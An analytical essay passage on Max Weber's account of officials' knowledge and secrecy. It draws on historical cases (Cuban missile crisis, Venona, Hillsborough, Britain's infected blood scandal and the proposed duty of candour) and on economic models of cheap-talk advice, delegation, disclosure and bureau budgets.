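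Kennedy would have been in the same position if the estimate had been a lie, since a president who cannot check a figure cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake. Fear of dismissal may deter officials from lying, but it does not prevent mistakes they haven't noticed. A second opinion also helps little if it comes from the same source. Kennedy trusted McNamara, a civilian, to control the military, but according to McCone's record, McNamara gave him the same 90 per cent figure as the generals, presumably because he got it from them.

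Information can also fail to reach the top even when nobody withholds it. On 12 and 17 September 1962, two Cubans who later fled the country saw lorries that seemed to be towing long missiles. The American centre that questioned refugees received more than 800 reports that month, many of them worthless, and circulated these two on 27 September and 1 October. The heads of American intelligence had already concluded on 19 September that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba.

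The civilians were able to re-examine the air strike in the second week because they worked for the president and could see the military's plans. A member of parliament who doubts a ministry's figures usually has no such access, and the officials may be able to refuse it by declaring the file secret.

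## Official secrecy: how information is closed to outsiders

In "Parliament and Government", Weber called the conversion of official information into secret information the most important instrument of power that officials have. He thought its main use was to protect the administration from control. For example, an engineer who wants to see a bridge inspection report needs only one helpful clerk, but if the ministry declares the report secret, the clerk can lose his post or go to prison for showing it. The threat of punishment makes official information hard for outsiders to acquire, just as the need for years of training makes specialist knowledge hard to acquire.

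In the bureaucracy chapter, Weber wrote that officials hide their intentions as well as their knowledge. A deputy who knows that a ministry wants a higher tariff will treat its figures with suspicion, but he may trust the same figures if he thinks the ministry is neutral.

A British case shows how much an official's hidden intention can matter. In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, recalls that an independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters. Alton (2026), in *The Hillsborough Bill*, writes that as a member of parliament he asked the chairman of the Police Complaints Authority for an independent inquiry. The chairman assured the chief constable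 of South Yorkshire in a note that he had done his best to "deflect" the complaint. Alton would have learned from the note that he was appealing to someone who was helping the other side, although it hid no facts about the crush.

Weber thought that officials welcome a badly informed parliament because it is powerless, but only as far as its ignorance suits them. A ministry that wants money for new bridges, for example, has good reason to tell deputies about the cracks in the old ones. Officials who can keep a file closed can also choose when to open it, so deputies see only what officials select. Deputies may draw conclusions from what is missing, but only if they know that the ministry has something to leave out.

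Officials also tried to stop parliament from learning from its own experts or from interest groups. Bismarck wanted that knowledge for the government, so he planned a national economic council. The Reichstag majority rejected the council, which Weber described as a weapon against parliament. Bismarck then accused the majority of wanting to keep officials from becoming too "prudent". According to Weber, Bismarck would never have let the Reichstag investigate the administration in return.

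### Secrecy for the task and secrecy for the office

Weber thought official secrecy was legitimate where an organisation faces a rival who could use the information. This is functional secrecy, which the task itself requires. A foreign ministry cannot negotiate well if the other side knows the lowest offer it would accept. An army has to hide its most important measures, and Weber thought this need was growing as war became more technical. Firms hide information from competitors, and so do political parties, despite their public congresses.

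Weber argued that officials' interest in power leads them to keep secrets far beyond the fields where they need to hide information from rivals. He called the official secret "the specific invention of bureaucracy" and thought that officials defended nothing else so fanatically. He found no good justification for it outside those fields.

Weber's clearest example comes from the Prussian church. The church authorities threatened to discipline any pastor who let a third party see a reprimand they had sent him, on the ground that this would expose them to criticism. Their wish to avoid criticism was the only reason for the secrecy, since no foreign power or competitor stood to gain from reading the reprimand, and the pastor whose privacy was at stake was the one who wanted to show it.

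The Persian treasury is a less certain case. Weber wrote that the shah's treasury officials had made a secret doctrine of budgeting and even used a secret script. The script was probably siyaq, an accountants' notation built from abbreviated number words. People outside the treasury could learn it, and accountants wrote manuals on it, so it may have begun as a convenience for accountants. But a ruler who cannot read such a notation is shut out of his own accounts as effectively as if officials had declared them secret.

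Prussian officials published statistics only when the figures could not harm their plans, which looks like secrecy for the bureaucracy's own benefit. But Weber also mentioned that German trade policy led the government to conceal production statistics, and he classed this as functional secrecy. A country negotiating tariffs may not want its rivals to know how much iron it makes, but concealing the figures also keeps deputies from checking the case for a tariff.

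Weber's two kinds of secrecy are two reasons for keeping something secret, and officials can have both for withholding the same file. He partly acknowledged this difficulty when he remarked that any conflict with outsiders tends to strengthen the group in power.

### Can an outsider tell the difference?

An outsider can sometimes recognise self-serving secrecy without seeing what is hidden, by asking whether any rival would gain from the information, whether the rival already has it, and whether the person it concerns wants it kept private. The secrecy around the Prussian reprimands was self-serving by this test.

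The test does not work for a file about a warship. If a deputy suspects that the navy is hiding a waste of money, the navy can reply that the file also gives the thickness of the armour. The deputy cannot judge that reply without reading the file, which is what the navy objects to.

In a hypothetical case, deputies ask a ministry for 100 files. The ministry releases the 50 that are harmless. Of the rest, 30 would help a foreign power and 20 would only embarrass the officials, but the ministry refuses all 50 in the same words. If parliament accepts every refusal, the 20 embarrassing files stay hidden. If it forces the ministry to release them all, it exposes 30 real secrets. Even a deputy who knew that 20 of the 50 refusals were self-serving would not know which ones to challenge.

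The ministry can also add to the 20 at little risk, since a new refusal will look like the old ones. Over time, such a system would probably produce too much secrecy, even if most officials were honest. An honest official also suffers, because he cannot prove that his refusal is justified.

The obvious way to check an office's reason for secrecy is to let someone outside it, such as a judge or a small parliamentary committee, compare that reason with the file's contents without making the file public. If no outsider may do this, there is still a difference between functional and self-serving secrecy, but only the officials can tell which applies, and they are judging their own case.

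### Moynihan and the Venona telegrams

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist who represented New York in the US Senate, took up Weber's idea in the 1990s. He chaired a commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997 and developed its argument in his book *Secrecy* the following year. Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what people may know rather than what they may do. People can look up ordinary regulations, but they usually cannot find out what secrecy covers. He also argued that government departments treat secrets as assets to hoard or trade with one another.

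Weber's examples are mostly of officials keeping secrets from parliament and the public, but Moynihan thought he had found a case where they kept one from the president. In 1943 the US Army began trying to read coded Soviet telegrams, a project later known as Venona. By the late 1940s its codebreakers could read parts of messages that pointed to Soviet agents in the American government and in the wartime atomic bomb project. Meanwhile, President Harry Truman was publicly dismissing congressional hearings on Soviet espionage as a distraction.

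Moynihan relied on an FBI memorandum of October 1949 that describes a disagreement between Admiral Earl Stone, who had just taken charge of the combined military codebreaking agency, and General Carter Clarke of the Army. Stone thought the president and the head of the CIA ought to know about the project. Clarke disagreed, and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with him. Bradley said he would take personal responsibility for informing the president if the contents required it. Moynihan concluded that the Army had never told Truman.

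The memorandum is good evidence that Bradley claimed the right to decide what Truman heard, but weaker evidence of what Truman did hear over the next three years, since Bradley saw him often and could have told him in a conversation that left no record. Some later writers, using the recollections of former intelligence officers, have argued that Truman did know, but nobody has produced a document from the time that settles it.

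Truman may also have received only part of the information. The FBI sent the White House reports about suspected spies, and it could have done so without mentioning that decoded telegrams supported some of the suspicions. Truman would then have known who was suspected but not the best reason to believe it. A president might reasonably discount a former spy's accusation as one person's word, but a Soviet telegram is independent evidence. Officials who keep a source secret can therefore mislead their political master even when everything they tell him is true.

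Clarke and Bradley had a respectable functional reason for secrecy. Codebreakers lose their advantage if the other side learns what they can read, but in this case the other side already knew. William Weisband, a linguist among the Army's codebreakers, was a Soviet agent, and so was Kim Philby, who arrived in Washington in the autumn of 1949 as British intelligence's liaison officer. Bradley could not have known this when he made his decision. But the American government kept Venona secret until 1995, long after it had identified both men. For most of that time, the secrecy hid the project more from Americans than from Moscow.

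Even if Truman did know, the case supports a modest version of Weber's claim. A general, whom Weber would have counted as an official, thought he should be the one to judge whether his commander-in-chief needed to hear about a very important matter. Truman could not have corrected that judgement, because he would have had to know of the project to ask about it.

### Infected blood and what ministers repeated

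In the 1970s and 1980s, the British health service gave many patients blood and blood products that carried HIV or hepatitis viruses. Some patients received transfusions. Others had haemophilia, a clotting disorder, and their doctors treated them with concentrates made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. The Infected Blood Inquiry, under the retired judge Sir Brian Langstaff, reported in May 2024 that more than 30,000 people had been infected and about 3,000 had died.

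Part of the inquiry's report concerns statements that officials drafted and ministers repeated. In 1983 the health department said publicly that there was no conclusive proof that blood products transmitted AIDS. This was literally true, since scientists had not yet established what caused the disease. But that May Spence Galbraith, who ran the national centre for monitoring infectious diseases, had written to the department to recommend withdrawing clotting concentrates made from American plasma. Patients deciding whether to accept an injection needed to know how likely the danger was, but the department told them only that nobody had proved it.

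Governments used a second claim for much longer. From the late 1980s, ministers of different parties spent many years answering demands for compensation or an inquiry by saying that patients had received the best treatment available given the medical knowledge of the time. The inquiry found that this claim was wrong and that nobody had properly examined the facts before adopting it.

A new minister usually inherits such a sentence in a folder of prepared answers. He has no memory of the events, so he depends on his officials to tell him whether the answer is true. By the 1990s, those officials may have had no better grounds for it than he did, because they had taken it from their predecessors. Weber described officials who know the truth and keep it from their master, but in this case much of the department may no longer have known it. That is harder to correct, because honest officials will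 repeat the error in good faith.

The inquiry also concluded that somebody in the department had probably authorised the destruction of certain files because they dealt with delays in screening donated blood for hepatitis C. Langstaff described a widespread habit of hiding the truth to save face and money, rather than a plot directed by a small group.

Ministers had their own reasons not to press for a better answer, since admitting fault would have been expensive for the government and embarrassing for its leaders. The case shows how secrecy can serve both officials and ministers against patients and parliament, but it is poor evidence that officials were steering ministers who wanted something else.

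### The proposed duty of candour

Langstaff asked the government to reconsider whether codes of conduct were enough to ensure candour. If it kept relying on them, he wanted senior civil servants to be legally accountable at least for giving ministers candid and complete advice.

The government's answer is the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law. Ministers introduced it in September 2025, and their factsheet named infected blood among the scandals behind it (Somers-Joce, 2025, *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour*). The House of Commons passed it unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute about the intelligence services. Lawless expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but Parliament's official page still showed it as unfinished on 26 November (UK Parliament, 2026, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*).

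Under the duty described in the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), an authority or official with grounds to think that they hold relevant information would have to tell an inquiry or a coroner without waiting for a request. This addresses a basic problem for outsiders, who cannot ask for a file they have never heard of. Once the person leading the inquiry gives a direction, the authority or official would have to hand over what is relevant, point out what is especially significant, and correct errors and omissions, all without favouring their own position. Someone who deliberately breaches the duty in order to impede the inquiry could go to prison for up to two years, and after a direction recklessness is enough.

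The bill also partly addresses the problem of files that only officials may judge. An intelligence officer with relevant secret material must give it to the head of the service, who must normally pass it to the inquiry. The head can apply to have disclosure restricted, but the inquiry must still receive as much of the material as is needed to decide the application. The service therefore has to show someone outside it why the secret deserves protection. A service can instead ask a minister to convert the investigation into a statutory inquiry, and the minister can then have the existing investigation suspended unless it is an inquest.

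The main limit of this duty is that it begins with an inquiry or an inquest. The government did not announce the Infected Blood Inquiry until 2017, more than three decades after Galbraith's letter. Candour in the years between would have depended on other parts of the bill. One requires each authority to adopt a code of ethics that covers candour. Another makes it an offence for an official to mislead the public intentionally or recklessly, if the official knows, or ought to know, that doing so is seriously improper. A prosecutor might struggle to prove this about wording as careful as "no conclusive proof".

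The offence also excludes many of the people who would say such a sentence aloud. In February, Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, asked the government why the offence did not apply to members of either house of parliament, who include ministers (Hansard, 2026). The criminal penalties for breaching the duty of candour apply to what officials tell investigators. They do not cover the daily advice to ministers that Langstaff had singled out, although Weber located the officials' advantage there.

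### What secrecy protects

Secrecy can also help a master. An official who expects to read his memorandum in a newspaper may leave out the doubts the minister most needs to hear, or give them only in conversation, so that no file records them. Kennedy's advisers argued for days about an air strike and a blockade before the public knew there were missiles in Cuba. Secrecy let them change their minds without looking weak, and it kept the Soviet government from preparing its reply before Kennedy had decided.

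This argument supports keeping advice from the public for a time, but not from the minister, and it becomes weaker once he has decided. It is also a much stronger argument for keeping opinions secret than for keeping facts secret. An official might be afraid to write that a policy is foolish if his name will appear beside the remark, but he has less reason to fear reporting how many patients fell ill.

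Privacy is a separate reason for secrecy, which Weber leaves out of his list of functional cases because he was thinking about rivals. A tax office that published everyone's returns would harm the people it serves. But an office can usually protect people by removing their names, and privacy cannot justify hiding a person's records from that person. Langstaff's inquiry found that doctors had tested some patients for HIV without their knowledge and then delayed telling them the result.

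Weber thought the public could control diplomacy only to a very limited extent. He wanted parliament to deal with sensitive matters in small confidential committees, which would question officials without informing the enemy. This gives up publicity but keeps the check on officials. It suits the warship file well, since three or four deputies can find out whether the navy is concealing details of the armour or the cost. They would still have difficulty acting on what they learned. A deputy who discovers waste in a confidential session cannot tell voters what he has read, and if he complains in general terms, the navy can answer that he has misunderstood a file nobody else is allowed to see.

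## A model of advice from a better-informed official

A minister who knows that his officials want larger budgets can allow for this when they advise him. He also keeps the right to decide, so it is not obvious why he should lose control. Weber never worked through this problem step by step, but economists later did, using simple mathematical models of one adviser and one decision-maker. Both are rational and hard to fool in these models, yet the decision-maker often defers to the adviser.

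### What a biased official can credibly say

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982). Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on repairing railway bridges. The right amount, θ, depends on the state of the bridges and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 100 million marks. The official knows θ from the inspection reports, but the minister does not. The official gives advice that the minister cannot check, and the minister then chooses an amount, y.

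The minister's loss is (y − θ)², so large errors hurt him disproportionately. The official's loss is (y − θ − b)², where b is his bias, the distance between what he wants and what the minister would want if fully informed. If b = 0.1, the official always wants to spend 10 million marks more than the bridges need, and the minister knows this.

The official cannot credibly tell the minister the exact right amount, because he can always gain by overstating it a little. If the minister took his figures at face value, the official would add 0.1 to each and get the sum he wanted. If the minister then took 0.1 off, the official would add 0.2.

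A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the official says only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The minister's best choice is then the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". The official can no longer exaggerate slightly, because he has to choose between two very different amounts. When the bridges need 0.25, he would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below". When they need 0.35, he truthfully says "above", because the 0.45 he would like is closer to 0.65. At exactly 0.3 he would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts.

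The official will report truthfully only if the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.3 for a bias of 0.1. If the line were at 0.5, the minister would choose 0.25 or 0.75. An official who knew that the bridges needed 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and would falsely say "above".

If the minister knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w, he chooses the middle and has an expected loss of w²/12. The probability that θ is in the lower range is 0.3, and the probability that it is in the upper range is 0.7, so his expected loss with the advice is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. Without advice he would choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The advice therefore helps him, although it is much less precise than what the official knows.

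Crawford and Sobel proved that advice in such a model always takes this form. The official divides the possibilities into intervals and in effect reveals only which one contains the truth. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the largest number of intervals. In this example, a bias of b allows n intervals only if 2bn(n − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 therefore allows two, 0.05 allows three, and 0.25 or more rules out informative advice. Dean adds that the choice of words does not matter, and that the official could use the names of football teams. These figures are for the most informative advice possible, because there is also always an outcome in which the official says anything he likes and the minister ignores him.

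This result differs from Weber's picture because the official cannot raise average spending when the minister knows his bias and reasons correctly. The minister spends 0.15 with probability 0.3 and 0.65 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.5, exactly what the bridges need on average. The minister's decisions are less accurate, however, and the distrust hurts the official too. The official's expected loss is about 0.041, and he would have none if he could make the decision himself.

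### When it pays to hand over the decision

If the minister lets the official decide, the official spends 0.1 too much every time, so the minister's loss is 0.1², or 0.01. This is about a third of his loss when he takes advice and decides himself. In money, the typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is about 29 million marks without advice, 18 million with it, and 10 million if the official decides. The minister gives up control because he loses less from the official's known bias than from his own ignorance.

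Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a master does better to hand the decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the master's uncertainty. In the bridge example with two intervals, the minister loses 1/48 + b² if he keeps the decision, which is always more than the b² he loses by handing it over. Once b reaches 0.25, the official can say nothing useful, so a minister who keeps the decision chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12. Handing it over is still better until b² reaches 1/12, when b is about 0.29.

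| Bias b | Loss with the most informative advice | Loss if the official decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 (no useful advice) | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 (no useful advice) | 0.090 |

When the bias is 0.27, the minister trusts the official so little that he would learn nothing by asking him. He still does better to let the official decide, because the official's choice at least goes up and down with the state of the bridges.

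But the minister has to hand over the decision for good. If he merely promises to approve whatever the official proposes, he can infer from a proposal of 60 million marks that the bridges need 50 million, and he will be tempted to cut it. The official will expect this and pad the figure, so the minister will again get only crude advice. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually makes the master worse off unless the conflict is extreme, probably because an official who fears a veto proposes what will pass, and his proposal then reflects less of what he knows.

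Later models show that the master does not always gain by handing over the decision. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to find out. He studies what matters to himself if the decision is his, but may study questions that matter to both of them if he has to persuade the master, who can then do better by keeping the decision. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* reaches a similar conclusion, for some degrees of disagreement, about a minister who hears a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias.

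In other models, the outcome doesn't depend on who has the right to decide. Many ministers can only accept or reject what officials put in front of them. *Accept or Reject* describes an adviser who recommends some bad projects along with enough good ones that an uninformed master still does best to say yes, so the outcome is the same as if the adviser had decided. In a case described by Deimen and Szalay, the master takes honest advice at face value, and the informed side gets its way whoever holds formal authority. These models come closest to Weber's monarch who imagines that he is ruling.

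### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) starts explicitly from Weber. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A master can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but he will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are similar enough.

In the model, the minister and the official look into several possible projects that seem identical at first. Some would do serious harm, so neither wants to choose blindly. With probability E the minister learns what each project would do, and with probability e the official does. If the minister learns this, he picks the project he likes best. If only the official learns it, he proposes his own favourite, and the minister approves it because on average it is better than doing nothing. If neither learns it,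 no project goes ahead.

The official's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e. For a busy minister with E = 0.1 and a diligent official with e = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so the official effectively decides 81 per cent of cases even though the minister always has the final say. The minister makes his own choice in 10 per cent of cases, and nothing happens in the remaining 9 per cent.

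Approving these proposals is sensible. Suppose the official's favourite project gives the minister, on average, 60 per cent of the benefit of his own favourite. The minister then gets 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.6, or about 0.59 of the greatest possible benefit, if he approves whatever he cannot judge. He would get only 0.1 if he rejected it all.

The right to overrule changes the result only when both are informed. If only one is, the uninformed one follows the other's suggestion, whoever has formal authority. With these numbers both are informed in 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, of cases, and in some of those they want the same project. Formal authority can therefore be almost worthless without knowledge, which is close to what Weber said about referendums and votes of no confidence.

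The minister could study the projects harder, but Aghion and Tirole found that an official who expects the minister to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Suppose the minister raises E to 0.3 and the official lets e fall to 0.5. The minister now gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.51, which is less than before, even though he has put in more time. If the official's effort fell by less, the minister would be better off than before, so closer supervision may or may not benefit him. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including a superior having too many subordinates, decisions being urgent, and several superiors having to agree before they can intervene.

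In their model, officials also have a reason to keep a minister ignorant. Suppose an official has background information that would make it easier for the minister to study the projects. Sharing it makes the minister more likely to choose for himself. The official will be able to propose his own favourite project with probability e, so he shares the information only if he gains more from the minister's favourite than he can expect from proposing his own. If e is 0.9 and the minister's favourite gives him 60 per cent of the benefit of his own, he withholds the information. An official with formal authority has no such reason for secrecy, because the minister cannot overrule him and may have something useful to suggest. In this model, then, the official keeps information secret because the minister has the right to overrule him, and that secrecy makes the right ineffective.

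A master can sometimes gain from not seeing the evidence. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, considers a drug company seeking approval in the United States. Suppose Congress would accept a trial with 500 patients, while the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, insists on 2,000. If the company can go straight to Congress, it will run the small trial. Congress gets better evidence by making the company persuade the more sceptical agency. This works only if the agency demands more proof than Congress does and the company still thinks the larger trial is worth paying for.

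### When silence looks guilty

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the master cannot check what the official says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with others in which people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, because the facts are verifiable. The two types of model roughly match Weber's two kinds of knowledge. A minister usually has to take an expert judgement on trust, but can check a fact from the files if the official shows him the page.

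Provable facts tend to come out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both showed this in 1981, assuming that disclosure costs nothing and that everyone knows the other side has the information. Suppose inspectors grade every bridge from 1 (worst) to 10, with each grade equally common. The ministry can show deputies a report or withhold it, and wants them to think well of its bridges. If deputies assume that a bridge with no report has the average grade, 5.5, the ministry will publish every grade from 6 up. Deputies then realise that the hidden grades run from 1 to 5 and average 3, so the ministry publishes the 4s and 5s too. The hidden grades now average 2, and the ministry publishes the 3s. In the end only the 1s are missing, and everybody knows that a missing report means a grade of 1.

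The process stops early if silence has an innocent explanation. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold forecasts whose release would change the share price but not the firm's earnings. According to the summary in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), he answered that outsiders may not know whether the managers have any information. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and appear to have no news.

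A legal category of secrets has the same effect, even when everyone knows that the reports exist. Suppose there are 100 bridges and the law makes the reports on 50 of them secret, whatever their grades, because army trains use those bridges. The other 50 reports include five of each grade. If the ministry also withholds the 20 reports with grades from 1 to 4, the 70 hidden reports have an average grade of about 4.6. Deputies do not know which reports the law covers, so they expect about a 4.6 for any bridge whose report is hidden. Publishing a 4 would lower their opinion of that bridge and publishing a 5 would raise it, so the ministry withholds the 4s and publishes the 5s.

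As with the refused files described earlier, the deputies can work out how many reports the ministry is wrongly hiding, but not which ones. A narrower law would help them, because the ministry can hide fewer bad reports when the law closes fewer reports overall. If the law closed only ten, the same calculation shows that the ministry would hide only grades 1 and 2.

Penalties work differently, by making disclosure costly. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) recounts earlier work by Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia, in which anyone whose news is not good enough to justify the cost keeps quiet. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that the cost must outweigh the benefit of disclosure to prevent it, so a small fine may change nothing. But a clerk who leaks an inspection report usually gains little for himself and may go to prison, so the threat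 is likely to silence him.

An office may also delay disclosure. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* finds that when evidence carries a date, people do best to release bad evidence only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the present situation. A ministry could, for example, publish a damning inspection report on a bridge only after rebuilding it, when it would be too late for anyone to act on the report.

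### Budgets and audits

The best-known model of officials exploiting their knowledge comes from the American economist William Niskanen (1971), who concluded in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* that most government bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit the politicians who fund them. As the political scientists Miller and Moe (1983) summarise his reasoning, bureaus resemble firms, except that they try to maximise their budgets instead of their profits, receive a lump sum from the legislature, and have an effective monopoly of information about the true cost of their services.

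Suppose a parliament values a first new bridge at 9.5 million marks, a second at 8.5 million, and each further one at a million less. Every bridge costs 6 million. A parliament that knew this would buy four, since the fourth is worth 6.5 million and the fifth only 5.5 million. It would pay 24 million for bridges worth 32 million, a gain of 8 million. But only the ministry knows the cost of a single bridge, and it offers a programme of eight for 48 million or nothing. Eight bridges are worth exactly 48 million to parliament, so it has no reason to refuse. The ministry then gets twice the budget it would have had for four bridges, and parliament loses the whole 8 million gain.

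This result holds only if the ministry can make an all-or-nothing offer. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that Niskanen's conclusion requires a bureau that can practise perfect price discrimination, charging its sponsor the full value of every unit. If parliament could order any number of bridges at 6 million each, it would order four.

The parliament in Niskanen's model is also strangely passive. Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1985), in *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority*, built a model of deception in budgeting that includes monitoring. They showed that under plausible conditions bureaus overstate the costs of their programmes and understate the benefits. Surprisingly, understating benefits can help a bureau. For example, a parliament that wants a fixed level of safety may pay for more inspections if it believes that each one achieves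 little.

Monitoring can give a bureau a reason to report honestly. Suppose a ministry can gain 2 million marks by overstating a cost, and parliament audits one estimate in five. The ministry keeps the money with probability 0.8, an expected gain of 1.6 million. If parliament cuts the ministry's budget by more than 8 million whenever an audit exposes an overstatement, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, and the ministry does better by giving an honest estimate. Parliament can therefore deter overstatement without knowing the true cost of every project, provided its auditors can recognise a false estimate.

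Politicians can also learn from results. In *Bureaucratic Advice and Political Governance*, an official recommends whether to adopt a project. If the politician adopts it, he learns whether it was good and can punish the official for bad advice. This makes it risky for an official to promote a bad project, but does much less to stop him from blocking a good one he dislikes. If he warns that abolishing a tax would ruin the treasury and the minister drops the idea, nobody finds out whether the warning was true. An official can therefore use his knowledge more safely to block projects than to promote them.

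The evidence on Niskanen's model is mixed, according to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (The Monkey Cage, 2013), partly because any test has to assume something about how closely politicians watch the bureau.

### What the models assume and Weber does not

The advice model assumes that the minister knows the direction and size of the official's bias. But Weber thought that officials hide their intentions and often believe themselves to be neutral. If the minister wrongly thinks that the bias is zero, he takes every figure at face value, and the official, whose advice would be vague if his bias were known, can steer the decision almost exactly where he wants. With a bias of 0.1, the minister loses only about 0.01, the same as if he had handed over the decision and less than the 0.031 he would lose by being properly suspicious. With a bias of 0.4, he would lose more than if he had never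 asked, and he would not know it.

The minister in the model also knows all the possible answers and their probabilities, and lacks only the fact that would settle the matter. Weber's dilettante is often worse off, since he may not know which questions to ask. The argument that an official's silence looks guilty fails when nobody outside the office has heard of the file.

In most of these models, the minister's decision takes effect as soon as he makes it. Weber's officials also carry out decisions, so they can let an order lapse, as the Kurmark Chamber did under Frederick. Ministers also have masters. Gailmard (2024), in *Reputation and Accountability*, models American political appointees whom the president can dismiss. Appointees who make policy may refuse to hand decisions to better-informed officials because that would make them look less expert. Those who manage large staffs may concede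 too much to them because open resistance would make the appointees look like poor managers. In both cases, the appointee does not make the choice that would serve the president best.

Weber and the model differ most over what counts as a loss. A minister in Dessein's model who hands over a decision is better off, with no loss to set against the gain. Weber would have asked who then defends the policy in parliament and resigns if it fails. His objection to rule by officials, which no value of b can represent, would stand even if they made better decisions than the minister could, because he thought that choosing between conflicting goals was a politician's job. *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy* (2012), a sympathetic review of this literature, complains that technical questions have pushed fundamental aspects of bureaucracy aside.

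The political scientists Waterman and Meier (1998) made the more basic objection that researchers had rarely tested two assumptions of models of this kind: that the master and the official want different things, and that the official knows more. They asked what happens when the difference in goals and the gap in knowledge both vary. Part of the answer follows from the advice model itself. If the bias is zero, the official can report the exact truth and the minister can believe him, however wide the gap in knowledge. If the official knows nothing either, he has nothing to reveal or conceal, whatever he wants.

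In the cases described earlier, Prussian ministers probably had little conflict with their statisticians, and British health ministers perhaps knew almost as much as the officials who drafted their answers on infected blood. Kennedy and his generals had both a conflict and a gap in knowledge, but the generals still seem to have advised him honestly. Weber's claim that officials' power is normally overwhelming requires a wide gap and a real conflict together, and how often the two coincide is an empirical question.

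## How a master can get knowledge of his own

A minister who doubts his officials can ask someone else who knows the subject, or find a way to see the facts himself. Weber noted that rulers had long surrounded themselves with rival experts and private staffs. For a modern state, he put his hope in a parliament with the power to question officials and experts under oath and to read the files.

### Rival experts around the throne

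Rulers who continuously needed experts set up permanent councils, such as the French Conseil d'État and the Prussian General Directory. Weber called these collegiate bodies because their members reached decisions together instead of obeying a single head. In the fully developed form, the ruler chaired the meetings. The responsible experts presented papers, the other members gave reasoned votes, and the ruler approved or rejected their resolution.

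This helps a dilettante because each expert has to defend his paper before people who can find fault with it. A king who cannot tell whether a canal will pay can still notice that the engineer and the treasury official disagree, and ask them why. Weber thought rulers used such councils both to exploit expert knowledge and to protect themselves from it, although people often overlooked the second purpose. He declined to generalize about how well this worked.

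Frederick William I, the father of Frederick the Great, almost never attended his ministers' meetings. He ruled by writing decisions in the margins of reports. According to Weber, he discussed the ministers' reports with the staff of his personal cabinet, and couriers took his decisions back to the ministers. Weber did not explain why this gave the king more influence than chairing the meetings would have. Presumably the ministers could not persuade him in person, and a written report committed its author to a claim that the king could hold against him later.

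Weber described the cabinet, in Russia as well as Prussia, as a "personal fortress" in which the ruler took refuge from expert knowledge, and said that the departments hated it. But the cabinet gave the ruler loyalty more than information. Its staff could tell the king that a report looked evasive, but the departments had the facts needed to replace it. A secretary who reads everything before the king does can also gain the same power over him that a prime minister has.

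Councils were also slow. Weber thought ministers with sole charge of a department replaced them once better communications and more technical business required quick, unambiguous decisions, and once rulers valued unified leadership more than thorough preparation. He observed that this usually happened as parliaments developed and public criticism increased. A government under attack in parliament probably did not want its own experts on record as disagreeing. Outside critics could do some of the checking that council members had done for each other, but only if they could learn what those members had known.

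### When a second adviser helps

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, extended the model of a biased adviser to a master who consults two such advisers, one after the other. He always gains from consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

In the earlier bridge example, an official wants to spend 10 million marks more than the bridges need. The most he can credibly tell the minister is whether they need less or more than 30 million. Suppose a treasury official also knows the state of the bridges, but wants to spend 10 million less than they need. The bridge official can then credibly say whether they need less or more than 20 million, and the treasury official can credibly say whether they need less or more than 80 million. The minister spends the middle of the range that remains, which is 10, 50 or 90 million.

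Neither official gains by lying, because a lie would move spending too far. If the bridges need 15 million, the bridge official would like to spend 25 million, but exaggerating would get him 50 million, which is further from 25 million than the 10 million he gets by telling the truth. If they need 85 million, the treasury official would like to spend 75 million, but understating the need would bring spending down to 50 million. The minister's expected loss falls from about 0.031 to about 0.019, and his typical error from 18 million marks to 14 million. Handing the decision to either official would still be slightly better for him, with an expected loss of 0.01, but keeping it now adds much less to his loss than before.

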